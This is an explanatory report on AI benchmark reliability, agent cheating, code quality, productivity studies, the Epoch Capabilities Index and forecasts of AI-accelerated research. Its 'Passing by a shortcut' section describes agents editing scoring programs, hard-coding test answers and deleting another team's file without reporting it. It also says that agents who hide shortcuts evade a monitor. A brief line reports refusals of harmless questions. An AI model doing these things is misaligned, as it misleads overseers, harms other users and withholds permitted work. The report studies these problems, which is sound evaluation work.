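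### Small gains in reliability over 24 months

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard set agents' accuracy against their cost. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set it against reliability, which they divided into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
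- Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, and how badly.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Each agent did every task five times. The team also tested the agents with five rewordings of the instructions and with tools that failed 20% of the time.

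Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models were better at estimating their chances of success and broke fewer rules. Most models also handled tool failures well. But even the leading models often failed to repeat a success, and many still did worse when the researchers reworded a request.

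Part of this result comes from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A model that fails all five runs gets a perfect 1, because the outcome is always the same. A model that succeeds in three of the five gets 0.04. The formula separates consistency from ability, as they intended, but a model's score can fall when it starts to solve tasks it used to fail. Pass^k never falls when p rises, so it would probably show more progress. The τ-bench results are also noisy because they cover only 26 tasks.

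### Have newer models closed the gap?

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested Google's newest models and their rivals on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models answered in a single turn without tools, so the results don't measure how well agents built on these models perform.

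The questions come in 136 families, and the four questions in each family differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times, and Kelly and colleagues calculated pass@4 and pass^4 from all possible sets of four answers. If a model got five of the six right, 5 of the 15 possible sets contain no mistake, so its pass^4 is 33%, while its pass@4 is 100%. The strictest measure is the chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right, four to each question.

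The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strictest measure. The table shows two of them, an older model and a lower-ranked one. Its last column, pass@4 minus pass^4, is the share of questions that got both right and wrong answers across four tries.

| Model | One try | Pass@4 | Pass^4 | All 16 in a family | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% | 91.5% | 81.9% | 54.2% | 9.6% |
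| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 3.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low effort | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% | 7.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest effort | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 6.4% |

On these short questions, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, almost always gives the same verdict in all four runs. Its remaining errors come from about 11 questions, spread over about ten families, that it gets wrong nearly every time. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra, wrong answers fell by a factor of 5.8 and failed families by a factor of 6, so consistency improved about as fast as accuracy.

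Other models still have a wide gap. Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try but 29 points behind on whole families, and about four of those points come from refusals to answer harmless questions. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same pass@4 (success in at least one of four tries) at low reasoning effort as at the highest, but its score on whole families is 18 points lower at low effort. Pass@4 alone would therefore not show any benefit from the extra reasoning.

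These scores are lower than the models would get on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of seven earlier models got wrong. None of the models in the table was among those seven, but GPT-5.5, the close predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, was. The two may share weaknesses, so the comparison could somewhat exaggerate the recent gain. People aren't perfectly consistent either. Four people tried the original question in each family, and all four got it right in only 86 of the 136 families.

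The two studies are compatible. The newest OpenAI model that Rabanser and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5, came before most of the improvement in the table. Their tasks also take many steps, and each step adds a chance of failure. There is good evidence that the leading models have become much more consistent at answering short questions, but it doesn't establish the same for long tasks.

### Passing by a shortcut

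A benchmark score reflects only what the scoring program checks, such as whether a piece of code returns the right values. An agent can sometimes pass that check without doing the task, for example by editing the scoring program, writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, or finding the official solution online. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent uses information that the task's designers did not intend it to have and that would not be available in the real situation.

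Shortcuts inflate an agent's average score. If an agent passes 80% of its tasks but uses a shortcut on a quarter of those, it solves only 60% of all tasks as intended. It might have solved some of the shortcut tasks properly if no shortcut had existed, so its success rate without shortcuts would be between 60% and 80%.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a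 report. A test that measured only disk space would count this run as a success.

Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, ten times the rate of GPT-6.2 Astra, although their scores on a single try at Humanity's First Exam differ by only one point. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a model gets its results.

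A cheating rate of 8.0% could mean that an agent always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest, in which case an employer could avoid giving it those kinds of tasks. It could also mean that the agent cheats occasionally in all 25, and the employer would then have to monitor every task.

Gray Swan measured cheating rates in its own scenarios, which it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. These rates can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks, where shortcuts may be easier or harder to find. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a warning that models that cheat are more dangerous when more is at stake. The concern is reasonable, but a cheating rate on ordinary tasks doesn't test it.

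Cheating is also hard to count. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions and flag cheating. The institute treats its figures as lower limits because the model may miss some cases. When detection is imperfect, an agent that hides its shortcuts well will look more honest than it is.

### Code that maintainers would accept

Even an agent that solves a task without taking shortcuts may produce work that people don't want. SWE-bench Verified gives agents 500 real bugs from open-source projects and runs automated tests on their fixes. In a real project, a programmer submits a fix as a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and maintainers review it before merging it into the main version.

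METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests as if deciding whether to merge them. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. To adjust for reviewers' strictness and inconsistency, METR divided each agent's merge rate by this figure. An agent with 34% of its fixes approved would therefore have an adjusted score of 50%.

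After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the automated tests. Agents scored 24 percentage points lower on average under maintainer review than on the tests. The size of this gap is uncertain because the baseline rests on only 47 human fixes. The baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap at roughly 17 to 30 points.

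Some rejected fixes were only wordy or did not follow the project's conventions, while others broke different parts of the program or failed to solve the problem. The tests also missed differences between models. GPT-5 passed them on 61 of the 95 bugs in the study and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality considerably worse than that of Anthropic's models.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments from reviewers, so the comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage in that respect. METR expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce acceptable code. The study is evidence against reading a score of 60% as "resolves 60% of real bugs".

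METR's comparison is weaker evidence about trends. The maintainers' scores appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the leading model at each date is included. METR took the fixes from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so today's acceptance rates may be much higher.

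The bugs were also small, and the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. In an earlier, smaller comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. Results from short fixes may not carry over to changes of that size.

### More code, but few more releases

A merged pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, through three generations of AI tools. The earliest tools complete lines as the programmer types, later ones edit whole files under supervision, and the newest work alone on an assigned task. Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their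 output changed.

| Stage of production | Output with all three generations of tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Someone who measured progress in lines of code would find a gain of more than 1,600%.

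Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This number describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, and 0.25 means not easily. If human effort stays the same, their model gives:

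gain at the next stage = [θ × A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

A is the factor by which the earlier stage's output grows. θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises for each 1% increase in what it receives. If θ is 0.5, doubling the supply of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Multiplying the supply by ten raises output by 26%, and no amount of additional code would raise it by more than that.

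Release counts can miss increases in output, though, because a developer who puts twice as much into each monthly version still has the same number of releases. Demirer and colleagues partly address this by looking at what people use. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four marketplaces studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

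### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief gave developers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged, with the help of AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

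The developers did not split their work into smaller pieces, which would have been the easiest way to meet the public target and the kind of gaming that Goodhart's law predicts. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of pull requests that added features or fixed bugs at least doubled. The share of changes that the company later reverted (undid) stayed flat.

AI accounted for only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month whose AI use had not changed, and cautiously estimated that AI caused a 46% increase. Spending on the main AI tool also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 for each pull request.

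This result need not conflict with the 30% rise in releases, because the two studies stop at different stages. Both found large increases in pull requests, but only Demirer and colleagues followed the work through to releases and users. He and colleagues say that their checks don't show the value of the added code. The company's pull requests could have doubled without its customers benefiting any more than before.

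The two studies also looked at different settings. Demirer and colleagues relied mostly on public projects and did not cover software that companies build for internal or business use. The company in the other study sells an online service to businesses. Such a firm can update its product continuously, so counting releases might miss even a large increase in what customers get. It also already had paying customers, while a new app has to find its users.

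The company had also eased one of the human bottlenecks, code review. Each reviewer faced twice as many pull requests, and the company handed much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed, with the share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment falling from about 39% to 21%.

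This makes the flat share of reverted changes less reassuring. A company reverts a change only after somebody notices a fault, and with fewer people reading the code, some faults may take longer to find. Other organisations show a milder version of the same shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with traceable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower.

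Counting pull requests also treats a one-line correction and a week's work as equal. For 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Epoch AI instead had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor's changes were estimated at more than 24 hours of work. This measure accounts for the size of each change, but it depends on the models' estimates, and code that takes a long time to write by hand isn't necessarily worth having.

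## How forecasters combine benchmarks into a trend

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of school competition problems on which the best published score was 6.9%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on the MMLU exam questions, but by less (57% forecast, 67.5% achieved).

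Almost all of the forecast error on MATH came from one model, Google's Minerva, which appeared in the last days of the forecast period. Google had given a large language model extra training on mathematical text, had it answer each problem many times, and used the most common answer. With only one attempt per problem, Minerva scored 33.6%. If Google had published a week later, the forecast would have been somewhat too high. A forecast for one benchmark on one date depends heavily on when a few models come out and how much computation their developers use on each question, which is one reason to combine many benchmarks.

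Some more recent forecasts have been too fast and others too slow. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, was too fast. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario, estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as predicted. But the group's expectations for the winter of 2025–26 were too slow. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that AI coding agents had improved faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. Cotra's January forecast of METR's time horizon also proved too low.

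Traders did better in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* The index combines many benchmarks. In March 2026, when the record was about 159, they thought the year's best score would most likely be 170–175, with a median forecast of about 172. The record reached 174 in November. The market closes on 31 December, so a late release could still change the result.

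### Scoring rules that create jumps

The way a benchmark gives credit can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. Raising accuracy from 80% to 95% a step lifts the score from 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, to 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If a model's error rate per step halves every year, the scores are:

| Year | Errors per step | Score on ten-step problems |
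|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 10% | 35% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 78% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 88% |

A forecaster who saw only the scores might expect little progress at first, then announce a breakthrough in the third year and a slowdown in the fifth, even though the underlying rate of improvement never changed.

In 2022 researchers at Google and elsewhere described "emergent" abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to gain abruptly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that scoring rules had produced most of these jumps. When the researchers tested GPT-3 family models on arithmetic, the share of completely correct answers rose sharply with model size, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. On BIG-bench, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two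 scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other the right choice from a list. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing similarly strict rules.

Users often need an answer that is entirely correct. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so a jump in the share of programs that work is real for the people running them, even if the model improved gradually. This is a good reason to report a score that counts only fully correct answers, but it doesn't justify extrapolating from that score.

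Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) disputed the finding itself. They found that on some tasks models stayed at the level of guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with scoring rules that gave partial credit. Scoring rules therefore explain many jumps but not all of them. A later study led by Schaeffer found that scores on multiple-choice tests remain hard to predict partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong option, as well as to the right one.

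Forecasters can avoid jumps caused by the scoring rule by extrapolating a measure that changes more smoothly. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI predicted its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate instead of the rate itself.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, Epoch AI joins several dozen of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the item response formula behind it:

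expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code for unusual tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from a score of 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same rise takes about 13 points.

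Models that took two tests link those tests. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 0.15 and the old one has a difficulty of 120:

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | not tested | 120 |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 134.6 |
| Late | not tested | 50% | 149.3 |

The middle model scored 90% on the old test, which places it 14.6 points above that test's difficulty. It scored only 10% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty is another 14.6 points above the model. The late model is therefore about 29 points ahead of the early one, although they never took the same test.

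An error in a linking score carries into the scores chained from it. If the middle model's developer had trained it on the old test's questions and raised its score to 95%, the late model would come out at 154.3, five points higher, without having changed. The order of the three models would stay the same. Zhu found this pattern in real data when auditing suspect linking benchmarks.

Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at once, using only benchmark scores, not release dates or compute. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end contain little information. In November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible capability values for each model. Bogaart and colleagues explain that this allows statements such as a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra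 is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The switch changed capability scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

### What a point means

Nothing in the data sets the size of a point. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, much as the Celsius scale gives water's freezing and boiling points 0 and 100. A score of 174 means nothing alone, but the formula converts a difference between two scores into expected results on any test in the index. A 14-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 3 on WeirdML and 19 on ARC-AGI:

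| Score before | WeirdML, 14 points later | ARC-AGI, 14 points later |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The same year of progress can therefore look like a dramatic change on one benchmark and no change on another. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that ratio still holds, a gain of 14 points a year would double the horizon every 4.3 months, which matches METR's estimate for the period since 2023.

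Fourteen points a year is the rate at which the best score has risen since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI put the earlier rate, for models without reasoning, at 6 points a year. The trend in this table comes from scores that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, so the last two rows test its predictions:

| Model | Release | Score | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
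| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | about 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | about 168 |

The line fitted very well for nearly two years. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored about six points above it, or five months ahead of the trend, at the very top of the 90% prediction interval (164 to 174). Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point. Astra had also scored above the line, though well within the interval.

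The choice of trend mattered far more than this recent deviation. Extending the pre-reasoning trend to November 2026 gives about 147, roughly 27 points below the record.

The index also doesn't account for cost, and a model that is excellent in one narrow field may get a low score. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for well-known tests more aggressively than others do, which would make their models look closer to the leaders than they are.

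### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A line that becomes steeper suggests that progress has sped up, but random variation can also bend a short series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested this on four measures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | strong evidence of acceleration |
| METR's 50% time horizon (logarithm) | strong evidence of acceleration |
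| An index of several mathematics benchmarks | strong evidence of acceleration |
| An index built from WeirdML's second version | no sign of acceleration |

The researchers tested eight kinds of curve on each series, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a much better test than comparing how closely the curves fit past data. They also prepared the data in four ways, so that a burst of minor releases would not be mistaken for faster progress.

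On the three measures that accelerated, separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models did best. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test doesn't establish whether progress changed pace once or is still speeding up. Forecasts for 2030 would differ greatly between the two cases.

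A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have used the winning model, because nobody outside the laboratories knew that a second line was about to begin. The three positive results also amount to fewer than three independent confirmations, because the general index and the mathematics index share mathematics benchmarks.

WeirdML could be the exception because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have had little reason to train for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change reliably. Epoch AI points out that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The acceleration in those fields is well supported, but the same test has not shown acceleration in other fields.

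### The missing unit

Gregory Lewis's objection, that AI ability has no unit like the degree Celsius, applies to the index. Suppose the best score goes from 100 to 110, 120 and 130 in successive years, and those scores are relabeled 1, 2, 4 and 8. The models would stay in the same order, and with a matching change to the formula, every predicted benchmark result would stay the same too. But a chart of the original scores would show steady progress, while a chart of the new ones would show a doubling every year.

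Epoch AI rules out the second chart by choosing a formula in which each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor. This is a convenient assumption rather than a finding about intelligence. Epoch AI says a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. It also says that the absolute slope is meaningless, but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress.

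This reply works only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Nearly all of the 6-point trend lies below 138, and nearly all of the 14-point trend lies above 137. If points are easier to gain in the upper range, perhaps because newer benchmarks reward skills that developers train for, progress could appear to speed up even if it hasn't. The ratio of 14 to 6 is therefore less certain than it seems from how well each line fits the scores.

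Some comparisons depend only on which model is better and when it came out, so changing the scale's units doesn't affect them. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. More than two months later, GPT-4.5, the best model without reasoning, scored lower, at 137.6. Growth in METR's time horizon, whose unit has a practical meaning, also sped up.

A natural unit matters less for prediction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, even though the method used no dates. A forecaster can extend such a line and convert the result into expected scores on particular tests. Those predictions can be right even if the index points used to make them have no deeper meaning. But the lack of a natural unit invalidates statements such as "halfway to human intelligence", and it weakens arguments based on the shape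 of a curve.

### Jobs that benchmarks don't test

A trend built from benchmarks also describes only the work that those benchmarks test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, compares 29 benchmarks with a US government list of 18,797 tasks in 923 occupations. Mercor, a company that makes benchmarks, used a language model to match test questions to tasks and counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it.

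By that standard, benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or 4.9%, and 208 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

| Group of jobs | Occupations with a covered task |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Management | 21 of 56 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

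Coverage is also uneven within a field. The benchmarks test many of the tasks that lawyers do but hardly any that legal secretaries or court clerks do, though AI could affect their work about as much.

The 90% figure is probably too high, because Mercor included only public benchmarks (plus its own) that ask a model to carry out a task and that the best models haven't saturated. It also limited the number of benchmarks from each field, and it calls the results provisional. On the other hand, five questions test little of a task such as advising clients about lawsuits, so some tasks counted as covered are hardly measured.

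An earlier study by Wang and colleagues, whose matching method Mercor followed, found a similar pattern. According to The Decoder, the study found that AI agent development focused almost entirely on computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US jobs. Management work is 88% digital but made up only 1.4% of benchmark tasks, and legal work made up 0.3%. The low legal share is compatible with Mercor's high figure for legal occupations because Mercor counted how many occupations the tests covered at all, while Wang and colleagues measured each field's share of the tasks.

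This gap is serious for anyone using the index to forecast effects on employment, but it matters less for forecasts of AI research, which is largely the programming and mathematics that benchmarks cover.

### From test scores to speed-ups

The AI Futures Project wants to predict when AI will automate AI research. In April 2026, its forecasters still considered METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence. By August they preferred "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Nobody knew how long a time horizon AI would need to replace those engineers, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough, whereas coding uplift is closer to what the forecasters wanted to predict.

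Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The date moves a lot with the inputs:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift of 20 reached |
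|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |

An uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study. METR thought the study's estimates were biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing its sample size, its framing and earlier research showing that people answer such questions badly. AI's effects on work are closer than test scores to what a forecaster wants to know, but so far they are harder to measure.

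### METR's estimate for Anthropic

For an estimate published in November, METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

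In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. All of them now expect an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. They also used several other methods, but said METR's report was the biggest single influence.

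It is tempting to see this as a move from benchmarks to direct measurement. But METR's published number comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is still the slope of a line on a benchmark scale, and it depends on how the line is drawn. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed in each case, METR's alternatives give:

| Analysis | Speed of progress | Speed-up due to AI |
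|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternatives | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.7 times |
| Highest of METR's alternatives | 2.9 times | 2.5 times |

Outsiders can't easily check the result either. The reference page *Epoch AI* says Anthropic's index draws on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, with so few links to the public data that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from helping its competitors. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and its researchers saw the hidden evidence, so their judgment deserves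 more weight than the visible data alone would justify. But they said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Two checks on the estimate

One check is to work out what doubling the rate of AI progress would require, as Cotra (2026) does in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as growth in training compute. If algorithms normally supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, a threefold gain requires researchers to work nine times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to about 10 because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

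Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which fits METR's estimate, but METR had warned that self-reports are weak evidence. Kwa (2026) of METR instead estimated uplift from output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that if the code was of equal quality and no wordier, coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. By Cotra's reasoning, an uplift of exactly 2 would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and overall progress by a factor of only 1.2. The code data are therefore consistent with METR's estimate but don't come close to establishing it.

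Epoch AI's public scores offer another check. These rates, in points a year, run from one model's release to another's:

| Period | Claude models | Best model from any company |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to August or September 2025 | 12.9 | 16.3 |
| From then to June 2026 | 22.4 | 14.9 |
| From then to November 2026 (whole period since 2025) | 24.4 | 19.1 |

The first row starts with Claude 3 Opus and ends with GPT-5 for all companies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic. The other rows start from those two models and end with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, so the rates are rough.

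Claude's public scores rose 1.9 times as fast after September 2025 as before, the same ratio METR found on Anthropic's private index. This match is good evidence that the acceleration was not caused by Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. However, the best score from any company was not rising faster by June 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been three points behind GPT-5, so some of Anthropic's rapid gain was catching up. The earlier period also includes months before Anthropic had a reasoning model, which makes the baseline slow. Claude's recent pace is about 1.7 times the 14-point trend for reasoning models.

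The baseline matters in practice because, according to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is crossed when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, while Anthropic said it might do so imminently. An estimate of 1.9 with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show who is right, because the range includes values both below and above 2.

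METR's report is better evidence than any public benchmark on whether AI is speeding up research inside a leading laboratory, because METR's staff could examine the research itself. But it is a weak basis for predicting a particular date. Most of the project's new estimates rely on data from one company, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is weaker support for those dates than it seems. Extrapolating the estimates also assumes that an acceleration observed for about a year will continue.

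Public scores will soon show whether progress has sped up. The old trend line reaches 174 in mid-April 2027. If the best models keep improving at Claude's recent pace, the record should be about 184 by then. A record still close to 174 would mean that Claude Fable 5.2 reached that level early but the old trend had not changed.
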